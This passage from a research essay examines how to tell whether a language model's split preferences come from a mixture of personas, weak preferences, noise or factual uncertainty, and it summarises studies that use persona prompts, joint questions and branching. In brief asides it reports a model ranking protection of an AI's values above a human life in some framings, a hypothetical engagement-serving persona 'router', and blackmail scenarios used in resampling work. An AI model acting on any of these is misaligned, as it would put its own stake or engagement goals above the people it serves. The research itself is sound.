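*p*(1 − *p*) = Σ *w*ₖ*q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ) + Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *p*)².

The first sum is the average variance within personas, and the second is the variance between them. If one persona always chooses the kayak and accounts for 70% of the answers, and another always chooses the horse and accounts for the other 30%, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

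| Personas behind the 70–30 split | Variance within | Variance between | Share between personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always kayak, 30% always horse | 0 | 0.21 | 100% |
| Every persona splits 70–30 | 0.21 | 0 | 0% |
| Two equally common personas, at 90% and 50% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 19% |

In an experiment, the researcher chooses the personas and how often each one answers. If the researcher chose ten keen kayakers and no riders, for example, there would be no variance between personas, whatever the model does by default. The last column therefore depends on the researcher's choice of personas as well as on the model.

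Using too few answers per persona or sampling at temperature 0 can make a split look more like a mixture than it is. If every persona has a true rate of 70%, their observed rates over ten answers each will still differ enough by chance to put about 10% of the variance between personas. Temperature 0 causes a larger error when, for example, two equally common personas pick the kayak 60% and 40% of the time. Only 4% of the variance is between them, but if they answer with one letter at temperature 0, one always picks the kayak and the other always picks the horse, so the share rises to 100%.

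### How much an assigned persona explains

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play someone with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD, or gave them no persona. In each of 3,473 conversations, the model described a workday and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the scores. Variation between runs under the same conditions accounted for 6.8%, differences in prompt wording for 0.5%, and differences between models for 0.3%.

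The 92% partly reflects how far apart the researchers set the personas, which scored 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 on average. The share would fall to about 17% if only the moderate persona and the runs with no persona (average 14.7) were used. The prompts also described ADHD characteristics that the questionnaire then asked about, so a model could answer by repeating what it had been told.

The runs with no persona are more relevant to an unprompted 70–30 split. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 to 4.0 under the assigned personas. A persona mixture could explain the extra variation, because the prompt doesn't specify a character. But the model was not switching between the low and high personas in these runs. A mixture of those two with the same average would have a standard deviation of about 14. Also, no run without a persona scored above 22, and the high persona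 never scored below 21.

The figure of 4.5 also pools seven models, whose averages may differ. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the standard deviation was 0.9 without a persona and between 0.8 and 1.2 with one, so leaving the persona out made little difference. For DeepSeek V3.2, it was 6.3 without a persona, a larger spread that a persona mixture or noise could explain.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas, each from the profile of one participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The profiles explained 70% of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, but 19% in the participants' own answers. Asking the same persona again added little variation, about 12% as much as the profiles left unexplained in the participants' answers.

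They conclude that a model acts less like a person with a given profile than like a judge estimating what such a person would typically answer. If 70% of people with a certain profile would take the kayak, a model that imitated one of them at random would take it 70% of the time, but a model that gave the typical answer would take it nearly every time. Firm answers under a persona prompt may therefore come from how models use persona descriptions, so they are weak evidence that firm characters exist without such a prompt.

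Sometimes the assigned persona has little effect on a model's answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas built from 26 attributes, such as age, hobbies and political ideology. When the personas rated 131 moral scenarios, ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. On one socially sensitive question, Qwen3-32B's most conservative and most liberal personas both clustered on the middle rating. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety "persona collapse".

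On a personality questionnaire, the same models often exaggerated the differences between personas. The persona descriptions set traits to low, neutral or high, and Qwen3-32B's high and low personas scored 13.7 standard deviations apart on average. In research on people, a gap of 2 counts as huge. A persona seems to matter most when its description nearly states the answer, which also fits the ADHD result.

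If a retired teacher, a soldier and a poet all split 70–30 on the kayak, the characters might share a weak preference, or the descriptions might not have affected the model's answers. A researcher could check by adding a question on which the three should clearly differ.

Ideology explained little of the variation in moral ratings, but other attributes could have contributed, so the rest wasn't necessarily random. Xiao and colleagues measured randomness more directly by having each persona introduce itself three times. Differences between personas explained 17% to 51% of the variation in the language of the introductions, depending on the model, and the rest was variation within the same persona. But this measures only style, and a persona could vary its wording and still choose the kayak every time.

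Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, rotated the same personas among five models in a simulated social network and measured how many comments each agent's posts received. With two models in the network, the underlying model explained 10.2% of the variance in comments and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the underlying model explained 31.7% and the persona 5.6%.

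They could also identify the model from an agent's wording 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. That comparison makes personas look weaker than they are, since there were far more personas than models to choose from, and 33% is 14 times the rate expected from guessing. The comment counts depend on how other agents reacted, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's own preferences. But the study shows that a persona prompt leaves much of a model's usual behavior in place, so two models told to play the same kayaker might make different choices.

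### Changing the task instead

A model may change character without being explicitly told to. Trhlik and colleagues assigned no persona and varied only the writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script, or none.

They compared every pair of tasks for each of five models and six questions about countries, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The count ranged from 15 out of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 out of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Paraphrasing the prompt for Llama 3.3 70B produced significant differences in only 3 of 30 tests.

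Trhlik and colleagues also fitted utilities to 50 outcomes under each task. The order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions in the vlog script and in none under the other three tasks.

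The exchange rates implied by the utilities varied too. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that spread would appear even if the task had no effect, because the estimates are noisy. The spread across five repeats of a single task would provide a baseline.

These shifts could mean that a vlog script brings out a different character than a school essay does, or that one character adapts to what the user seems to want. Trhlik and colleagues say they did not separate these explanations. A difference between tasks also does not show a mixture of characters within any one task.

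Trhlik and colleagues have released more than 1.2 million choices, which other researchers could still use to test a simple version of the persona mixture, in which the task changes only how often each character appears. Suppose there are two firm characters and a vlog prompt raises the first one's share from 70% to 85%. Every pair on which they disagree should then move from 70–30 to 85–15, and pairs on which they agree should not move. If the task instead changes the values of a single chooser, different pairs can move by different amounts.

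The condition with no stated task is not neutral either. There, the models' reasoning was formal and heavily hedged, and all five ranked Global North countries higher than they did on average across the tasks. An "unprompted" 70–30 split is therefore still measured under one particular kind of prompt.

### From assigned characters to ordinary answers

Even if a model makes firm and opposite choices under two persona prompts, its ordinary answers need not come from those two personas. A single chooser with a weak preference for kayaks could still play a keen rider when instructed to. The result shows that the model can play both parts, which is consistent with every reading of the 70–30 split.

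A split that persists after the model is assigned a persona is also inconclusive. If the model splits 70–30 when told to be a retired teacher, the prompt may have left open whether the teacher likes the outdoors. Some samples could express a teacher who does and others a teacher who prefers to stay indoors, so the prompt would have narrowed the mixture of personas without removing it.

To connect the two situations, a researcher could collect ordinary replies in which the model writes something before it chooses, use a classifier to label the character in each reply, and check whether the label predicts the choice. The researcher should remove the choice and any discussion of kayaks and horses from the classifier's input, because a paragraph praising rivers would predict the kayak whichever reading is correct. The label would then depend on other signs of character, such as caution, humor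 or attitudes to money.

The variance formula then applies to the labels. Suppose the classifier puts 70% of replies in one group, where the model picks the kayak 95% of the time, and 30% in another, where it does so 12% of the time. The labels would explain 69% of the variance in the choice, which would be good evidence that something about the character affects it.

A low figure would be harder to interpret, because classification errors quickly weaken the relationship. If the two characters are completely firm but the classifier mislabels 20% of each one's replies, the labels explain only 32% of the variance instead of 100%. The researcher could estimate the error rate by running the classifier on replies from assigned personas, although those replies may be easier to classify.

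A model's questionnaire answers and its writing can also suggest different characters. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, models with no assigned persona had an average ADHD score of 14.7 based on their questionnaire answers, but raters who read their descriptions of a workday gave them 2.2.

The labels should also predict choices on new pairs of options. Suppose 70% of the model's ordinary replies look like a kayaker's and 30% like a rider's. When assigned those personas, the model picks a tent over a sofa 95% of the time as the kayaker and 40% of the time as the rider. If the shares stay fixed, it should pick the tent in 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 40% = 78.5% of its ordinary answers. A rate of 50% would count against this mixture. One pair of options is a weak test because many pairs of characters could produce the same rate. A stronger test would use the same shares to predict choices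 on dozens of pairs of options.

One-letter answers contain no text to classify, so a researcher could instead ask several questions in one conversation and check whether the answers fit one character. The researcher could also examine the network's internals, where Gilg and colleagues have studied utilities fitted separately for each persona.

### Why one might expect a mixture

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give one reason to expect several characters even without a persona prompt. In their version of the simulator view, a language model maintains many possible characters, each weighted by how well it fits the conversation so far, and every new word changes the weights. A short question about kayaks would rule out few characters, so different samples could easily continue as different characters.

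They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The model agrees to think of an object, answers yes-or-no questions until the player gives up, and then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, which suggests that it never settled on one.

If a regenerated reply switches from the kayak to the horse, that doesn't establish a persona mixture, because a weak preference or a coin flip could also cause the switch. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents the characters. Their account mainly concerns base models, which have had no post-training.

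In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) focus on post-training instead, and call the helpful character it favors the Assistant. On their account, pre-training gives the network a distribution over possible characters for the Assistant, and post-training updates that distribution as if each training reply were evidence about the Assistant's character. The result is still a distribution, so both chance and context can affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run.

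This account suggests a mixture is more likely on some questions than on others. Suppose that before post-training the Assistant is rude with probability 70% and polite with probability 30%, and that the polite version is twice as likely as the rude one to write each training reply. After ten such replies, the polite version has a probability of 99.8%. Now suppose a kayak-lover and a horse-lover would have written exactly the same training replies. Post-training then gives no evidence about which one the Assistant is, and a 70–30 mixture stays at 70–30.

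Real training would probably affect answers to the kayak question at least slightly, because traits tend to come in groups. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. If polite characters in the training text tend to prefer kayaks, training for politeness would also make the Assistant more likely to choose one.

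The persona selection model is also compatible with graded preference. Post-training could leave a narrow distribution of nearly identical Assistants, each of which picks the kayak 70% of the time. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is a single coherent persona, but they also don't specify how much its possible versions differ. The variance between characters would measure this difference for a particular question.

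They also consider a "router", a simple mechanism that post-training might create to choose which persona answers. The router could serve a goal that none of the personas has. For example, if a model is trained to keep users engaged, its router might pick whichever character seems likely to interest the user. A 70–30 split could then depend partly on what keeps people talking, and the characters' shares could change from one question to the next, as with the holidaymaker and the commuter.

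One of their experiments suggests that a model's preferences can also influence text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In the prompt, a user promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and the message stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

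Marks and colleagues tested 50 versions of the coin flip, swapping which task went with heads, so a habit of writing "heads" can't explain the overall pattern. Claude tended to favor the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. If a preference affects the text no matter which character is speaking, then identifying the character won't fully explain the choice. But these tasks were among Claude's most and least preferred, so the experiment is weak evidence about mild preferences, such as one between a kayak and a horse.

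## Several questions in one conversation

Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse 70% of the time, and a tent over a sofa 70% of the time. A researcher can measure both percentages by asking the two questions in separate conversations. Asking both in one conversation, and repeating that conversation many times, also shows whether the model tends to pick the kayak and the tent together.

| Source of both splits | Kayak and tent | Horse and sofa | One of each |
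|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm characters, one for kayak and tent (70%), one for horse and sofa (30%) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Two equally common characters, who pick the kayak and the tent 90% and 50% of the time | 53% | 13% | 34% |
| One chooser with two weak preferences, or independent noise | 49% | 9% | 42% |

If character *k* gives a share *w*ₖ of the answers, picks the kayak with probability *q*ₖ and picks the tent with probability *r*ₖ, then

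P(kayak and tent) − P(kayak) × P(tent) = Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − 0.7)(*r*ₖ − 0.7).

This excess is 0.21 for the two firm characters, 0.04 for the two milder ones and 0 for the single chooser. These figures match the variance between personas in the earlier calculation, but here the researcher can find them without knowing who the characters are. Detecting an excess of 0.04 takes a little over 200 conversations.

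Asking the questions in separate calls loses this information. Each call makes a fresh draw, so if the kayak and tent answers came from different conversations, even two firm characters would produce 49%, 9% and 42%.

A weak preference and noise share the last row of the table, so joint answers can't separate them. An excess of zero doesn't rule out firm characters either. The pairs would look exactly like independent noise if 49% of samples came from a character who wants the kayak and the tent, 21% from one who wants the kayak and the sofa, 21% from one who wants the horse and the tent, and 9% from one who wants the horse and the sofa. This explanation becomes less attractive with more questions, because with ten questions it would need 1,024 characters, one for each possible set of answers.

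Researchers who simulate survey respondents face a similar problem. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) tries to reproduce the whole set of answers that one person gives, as well as the percentages on each question. It uses Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well a set of *r* answers hangs together:

α = *r*/(*r* − 1) × (1 − sum of the answers' variances / variance of their total).

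For ten questions that all split 70–30, alpha is 1 if the two firm characters answer them, 0.70 if the two milder characters do, and 0 if the answers are independent.

### Repeating a question within a session

To test whether people keep the same preference for a while, Birnbaum asks each question twice within a session, with other questions in between, and then runs more sessions. The model behind this true-and-error design assumes that a person's true preference stays the same within a session but can change between sessions, and that each answer has a probability *e* of being a slip. If the person truly prefers the kayak in a share *t* of sessions, the pairs of answers have these probabilities:

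- kayak twice: *t*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *t*)*e*²
- horse twice: *te*² + (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*)²
- one of each: 2*e*(1 − *e*)

We can therefore work out the slip rate from contradictions within a session, and then use the overall percentage to get *t*. In all three rows below, the model picks the kayak 70% of the time overall.

| Sessions with contradictory answers | Slip rate | Sessions in which the person truly prefers the kayak |
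|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 18% | 10% | 75% |
| 42% | 30% | 100% |

Someone with a constant weak preference would also contradict themselves in 42% of sessions, and the true-and-error model would treat this as a 30% slip rate. The design can distinguish changing preferences from steady ones, but not a weak preference from response errors.

The other questions help keep people from remembering their earlier answer, but a language model's earlier answer stays in the text it processes. A model that repeated its previous answer only for consistency would never contradict itself, so the analysis would report a 70–30 mixture of firm preferences.

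### How one answer affects the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much earlier answers influence later ones in 22 open-weight models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects. The questions about chess, for example, included whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's own turn, asked a different question about the same subject, and measured the log-odds of "Yes". The coupling is the difference in these log-odds between the two written answers.

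The coupling offers a way to compare models with hypothetical characters. It equals the logarithm of

P(Yes, Yes) × P(No, No) / ( P(Yes, No) × P(No, Yes) ),

provided the researcher reads the probabilities at temperature 1. If "Yes" stands for the kayak and the tent, the two milder characters would produce a coupling of 0.87. The two firm characters would produce an infinite one, because they never give mixed answers.

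A link between the answers to Armstrong's questions is weak evidence for a mixture of characters. The questions are about the same subject and often related in meaning, so a single chooser who was unsure what counts as a sport would also give linked answers. The main prompt also told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a survey, which encourages it to keep answering as one particular person. Armstrong used a helpful-assistant prompt as a check.

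When answers are one letter long, forcing the first answer can't distinguish a model that is staying consistent with that answer from one that was already playing a particular character. Nothing before the first letter varies between runs, and the network has no separate record of whether the software drew the letter or a researcher typed it. The probability of the tent is therefore the same after a forced "kayak" as after a sampled one, and forcing only reduces the number of samples needed.

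Armstrong also found a single direction in each network's internal activity that carries most of the coupling. Removing it left at most 17% of the coupling in every network. But this doesn't show whether the coupling comes from a tendency to stay consistent or from using the first answer as evidence about which character is speaking, because both would depend on that one-word answer.

Forcing an answer is more useful when the model reasons first and the reasoning stays in the conversation. A researcher could take reasoning that led to the kayak, change the final answer to the horse, and then ask about the tent. If the model favors the tent as strongly as before, something in the reasoning links the two choices. If it switches to the sofa, the stated answer links them.

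### A character that nobody drew in advance

A model can behave as if it had drawn a character at the start even if it did no such thing. A theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why. Take an endless series of kayak-or-horse answers in which order doesn't matter, so that every series of *n* answers with *k* kayaks is equally likely. De Finetti proved that the probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a rate θ once, at the beginning, and then generated each answer independently at that rate:

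P(a given series with *k* kayaks) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ *F*(dθ),

where *F* is the distribution from which the rate comes.

An urn holds seven kayak balls and three horse balls. After each draw, someone returns the ball and adds ten more of the same kind. The chance of a kayak is 70% on the first draw, then 85% after a kayak and 35% after a horse. Two draws give two kayaks 59.5% of the time, two horses 19.5% of the time, and one of each 21% of the time. Over a long series, the share of kayaks settles at a level that differs from series to series, as if each series had its own character, although nothing in the urn fixed that level beforehand. If someone adds a million balls each time instead of ten, the urn behaves almost exactly like the two firm characters.

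A language model could work much like the urn, using each answer as evidence about who is speaking to adjust its later predictions. Counting how often answers occur together cannot distinguish this from drawing the speaker first, because both procedures give the same probabilities.

The theorem applies only if order doesn't matter, which isn't guaranteed for a language model. Researchers can test this by reversing the order of the questions. Suppose the kayak question splits 70–30 and the tent question splits 50–50 when each comes first. A model that always matches its first answer, pairing the kayak with the tent and the horse with the sofa, will pick the tent 70% of the time if the kayak question comes first and 50% of the time if the tent question does. Characters drawn in advance, whose choices don't depend on the order, would pick the tent at the same rate in both positions. The test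 works only if the questions have different splits, because with two 70–30 questions the matching model would give the same results in either order.

The coupling should also be the same in both orders, because swapping the two questions doesn't change the formula. Armstrong asked every pair in both orders, so this could be tested with the existing data. The urn would remain a possible explanation unless the couplings differed, which would count against characters with fixed views.

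### Secrets that the model never chose

Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a model can name a different object when its reply is regenerated. As with the urn, each answer narrows the possibilities, but nothing fixes the outcome beforehand. They add that a model could settle on one object by writing it in a hidden monologue, or in encoded form in the visible conversation.

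They argued this without running an experiment. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler game in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, supplied a reply in which the model said it had done so, and asked whether it was a particular number. They repeated this 200 times for each number. If a model had one number in mind and answered honestly, the rates at which it said "yes" to the ten numbers would add up to 1.

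For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was within 0.05 of zero, because these models almost always said "no". One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 when the range was 1 to 10, but this good result was probably a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a sum near zero could also mean that the model has a number in mind and denies it.

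Beckmann and Butlin argue that more than the transcript connects one part of a conversation to the next. Attention, the mechanism by which a network uses earlier text, also carries forward the results of earlier computation. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after a hundred others draws on 64,000 such links. However, all of this is computation on the same text, so it could preserve a number that the network arrives at in every run, such as 7, but not a different random number in each run, unless the draw had left a trace in the text.

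Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report evidence that a model makes some of the same choices in nearly every run. They gave a post-trained model and its base version eight prompts, such as "Think of a food", and sampled 50 replies to each. The post-trained model's replies covered fewer topics for all eight prompts. From this they conclude that the model commits to a topic before it writes anything. If so, that commitment comes from the prompt and is much the same each time, which is closer to one fixed character than to a mixture of personas.

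### Asking in parallel branches

Researchers can keep a model from seeing its answers to earlier questions by asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used this method to test whether a model keeps a secret word. After four turns of Hangman, they asked the model to reveal its word in one copy. In each of the other copies, they asked whether the secret word was a particular candidate. They tested five candidates that fitted the letters so far, including the revealed word. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four.

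They also proved that no model given only the public conversation is guaranteed to pass. If two words fit everything said so far, some next question has a different correct reply for each word. But the text is the same in both cases, so the model's reply probabilities are too.

Four open-weight models passed 2% to 12% of the time in Hangman, and 2% to 26% in a game where the secret was a patient's illness. When the researchers kept the models' private reasoning in the context, the pass rates rose to 82% to 98% in Hangman. In the illness game, they rose to 54% to 82% for three models, but only to 16% for Qwen3 32B. Some failures came from the way a model tended to answer. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every candidate, including the word it had revealed.

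Baldelli and colleagues note that chat systems discard a model's private reasoning between turns. If a character appeared only in that reasoning, only its effects on the visible reply would carry over to later turns.

The same method allows a version of Birnbaum's design for language models that avoids the memory problem. The researcher lets the model write some text, makes two copies of the conversation, and asks the kayak question in both. If that text has already fixed a firm character, the copies always agree. If it has fixed nothing relevant, they disagree 42% of the time. The shared part must include text sampled from the model, because two copies of a bare prompt are two separate calls.

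In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) let a model begin its reasoning, branched it into several continuations, and compared the beliefs expressed in each. They report that beliefs changed meaningfully during reasoning, so a model can come to hold a different view in one conversation than it does in general.

Their main analysis asked for 16 different judgments on each case, such as whether to test a particular patient for kidney disease. It assumed that one hidden number per case explained all the links between those judgments. For the most capable language models, using this number to predict judgments gave the right order in 80% to 95% of comparisons. But the links come mostly from differences between patients, so the result doesn't show that anything varies between repeated conversations about one patient. Fitting the same statistical model to many conversations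 about a single case would test for such variation.

### Finding where a choice becomes settled

Sampling continuations from many points in one reply can show where a 70–30 split turns into a near-certain answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. At each position in a reply, they tried up to ten alternative tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. In one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely until the model wrote a different actress's first name, after which nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer.

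They found at least one sudden change in 63% of replies to a puzzle about the last letters of names, but in none of the replies to a question about coin flips. Some changes came at an opening parenthesis. If something that trivial settled the kayak question, it would be hard to attribute the result to a character's values, although the parenthesis might lead into a passage that mattered. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and most of the tasks had right answers, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence of current models' preferences.

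*Thought Anchors* (2025) tests whole sentences by generating 100 continuations with a given sentence and 100 from the point just before it, then comparing the final answers. Forcing an immediate answer would miss that a sentence can matter even if the model would have written it later anyway. *Thought Branches* (2025) applies resampling to decisions, including in scenarios where a model may blackmail someone. It removes a sentence repeatedly because the model often brings the same idea back. If a model always returns to the cost of feeding a horse, the wording of any one sentence about feed probably didn't decide the choice.

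For questions with a correct answer, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes a model's "commitment", the probability that it would be correct if forced to answer now, from its "verdict", the probability that its final answer will be correct. Applying these measures to the kayak example gives an average verdict of 70% throughout the reasoning, because averaging over all the ways the text could develop must give back the original probability. The average commitment could start at 50% and drift up to 70%. Only the verdict shows where a random draw settled the outcome.

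Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tracked commitments in gpt-oss-20b as it navigated a grid with a key and a locked door. They forced a move at many points in its reasoning. At the median, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes. Where the text also stated a decision, the preferred move had almost always settled first. These timings may not apply to a choice between a kayak and a horse, because a model working out a route has more reason to change its preference.

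They also inserted reasoning from one decision into another, and the forced moves followed the inserted text. A character expressed in the reasoning could therefore strongly influence the choice, but so could a factual mistake.

Uncertainty about the next token is a poor way to find these points. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a long solution to a math problem in which six of the ten places chosen for high uncertainty came after the outcome was settled. At those six, the model was only choosing between ways to say the same thing.

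A researcher could combine branching with joint questions. After finding the sentence that settles the kayak question, they could ask the tent question at the points just before and just after it. If the sentence also settles the tent question, it has changed something broader than the model's view of kayaks.

### Growing certainty

Post-trained models also become more certain when they read their own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured this by entropy, which is low when a model gives most of the probability to a few tokens. Across several families of models, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on other text. When five models read each other's replies to the same prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this effect. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and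 grew with model size.

Answering one question could change how the model answers the next, which could make the answers seem more closely linked than they are. Suppose the model picks the kayak 70% of the time and the tent 70% of the time in separate conversations, but picks the tent 84% of the time after answering the kayak question. Even if the tent answer doesn't depend on whether the model chose the kayak, it would pick both 59% of the time, compared with the 49% expected from separate conversations. Researchers should therefore calculate the expected rate of joint answers from each question's percentages in the same position.

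That comparison isn't always enough, because Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that surprising text raises entropy. Suppose the tent's share is 84% after the model makes the expected choice, the kayak, but only 60% after it makes the surprising one, the horse. The excess is then 0.05, slightly more than the two milder characters produce, even though no preferences have changed. This effect always links one popular choice with another. Characters can also link a popular choice with an unpopular one, so a good test would include pairs of questions where they should do so.

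### A test nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have measured whether a model's answers to unrelated preference questions vary together across repeated conversations with the same prompt. Armstrong's study comes closest, but its questions are related in meaning.

A direct test would need questions whose answers are linked only by a character's values. The kayak and the tent are a poor pair because an assumption that the recipient lives in the countryside would favor both. Experiments with assigned personas could suggest better pairs. For example, the same personas might disagree on both a question about charity and a question about music. The researcher should vary which letter stands for which option, so that repeating "A" doesn't look like a consistent set of tastes.

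The model could first write a paragraph on an unrelated topic, such as an ordinary morning. The researcher would ask each of the two questions in a separate copy of the conversation and read the answer probabilities directly, which would give two precise percentages per paragraph. Over several hundred paragraphs, a clear correlation between the percentages would show that something in the writing affects both choices. If each percentage hardly changed from one paragraph to the next, the writing would not have brought out characters who disagreed about either question.

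## Separating doubt about facts from weak preference

Suppose a model has to give $1,000 to either a charity that hands out malaria bed nets or one that digs wells, and it picks the nets 70% of the time. It may like the bed-net charity slightly more. Or it may care only about saving as many lives as possible and be unsure which charity does that. In the second case, the model's preference is firm, and the 70–30 split comes from doubt about a fact.

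Economists have the same problem with people. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that when people choose without knowing the outcomes, their choices fit many combinations of beliefs and preferences. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player offers to share a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Many people offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of player, who combine one of two preferences with one of three beliefs. With $10 to share, the offers are:

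| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Wants the most money for themselves | Cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for everything | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six players offer half, and two of those four are selfish. In the middle row, even knowing the player's belief doesn't reveal their preference, because both preferences lead to the same offer. A researcher would have to change the belief and see whether the offer changes.

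Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that people know the true probabilities, which Manski finds implausible. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings from college, a researcher who assumes they account for it can wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, someone who knows that bed nets save more lives than wells, and assumes that the model has the same information, could mistake the 30% of answers that favor wells for a weak preference for saving lives.

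*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) runs into a similar limit with language models. It explains a model's choices in terms of beliefs, utilities and sensitivity, which is the tendency to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Its method recovers sensitivity cleanly, but choices under uncertainty provide little information about beliefs and utilities separately.

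### A 70% belief need not produce a 70–30 split

Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to the nets saving more lives, and the difference in lives saved would be the same whichever charity is better. The nets then have the higher expected number of lives saved. A model that has a firm preference for saving lives and always acts on this estimate will pick the nets every time, and it would do the same if the probability were 51% or 99%.

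The split appears if the model's belief varies between runs. In 70% of runs, the model might focus on malaria deaths and conclude that the nets save more lives. In the other 30%, it might focus on dirty water and conclude that the wells do. It then picks the charity it favors in each run, so the total is 70–30 whether it was 60% or 99% sure of each conclusion.

This cannot happen with a one-letter answer, because the network repeats the same computation each time. Doubt could still produce a 70–30 split if the network turned its belief directly into an answer probability. That would be natural for a question of fact, such as which charity saves more lives, although Keeling and Street doubt that answer frequencies measure confidence even then. A network that treated "Which would you fund?" the same way would also split 70–30 on that question, and would save fewer lives on average than by always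 picking the nets.

### Stating the missing fact

To separate doubt from weak preference, a researcher can tell the model that the nets save more lives per $1,000, that the wells do, or that both save the same number, and then sample again. The researcher can also leave the model in doubt but raise the stakes on one side. In the last column of the table, if the wells are the better charity, they save three times as many extra lives as the nets would if the nets were better.

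| Source of the original 70–30 split | Told nets save more | Told wells save more | Told both save the same | Stakes on wells tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm wish to save lives; 95% sure of the nets in 70% of runs and 12% sure in the rest | 100% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Graded wish to save lives; settled 70% belief in the nets | 89% | 11% | 50% | 40% |
| Firm wish to save lives; settled 70% belief; coin flips in 60% of answers | 70% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
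| Weak taste for nets; no interest in how many lives they save | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Each figure is the share of answers that pick the nets. In the second row, a 70% belief gives the nets an expected advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the extra lives at stake, which corresponds to the original log-odds of 0.85. Certainty raises the advantage to 1 and the log-odds to 2.12, a share of 89%.

Telling the model only that the nets save more doesn't distinguish the last two rows, because the prediction in both stays at 70%. The predictions differ when the model is told that the wells save more.

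These designs separate beliefs from values, but they don't show how many characters are behind the choices. The first row could also come from two characters who both want to save lives but disagree about which charity does so, and the last row could come from one character who always prefers nets and another who always prefers wells.

Adding a fact can also change the framing. A sentence about lives saved suggests that the person asking cares about lives, and it might bring out a character who cares about them too. In the hotel study, a shorter description of the club more than halved what Llama would pay for it, which could be due to the missing facts or the less enticing wording. The original prompt could reduce this problem by mentioning that one charity saves more lives than the other, without naming it. The versions that state the fact would then differ mainly in which charity they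 name.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, propose a way to detect such side effects. They gave models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked for the probability of illness. From both sets of answers, they estimated how much weight each model's decisions gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. A diagnosis at a stated probability of 20% makes sense if a missed illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, but not if the two are equally bad.

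They then added the true probability to the prompt and again estimated how heavily the model weighs errors. If the new information changed only the model's beliefs, the estimates should stay roughly the same. If the estimates shift enough to affect the results, the prompt has also changed how the model weighs errors.

All the models had trouble describing the costs that best explained their decisions, so asking for the costs was a poor substitute for estimating them. The models also had trouble adopting costs that the prompt specified. However, the estimates give only the ratios between costs, not how strongly the model cares about any of them.

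### Comparing choices with stated probabilities

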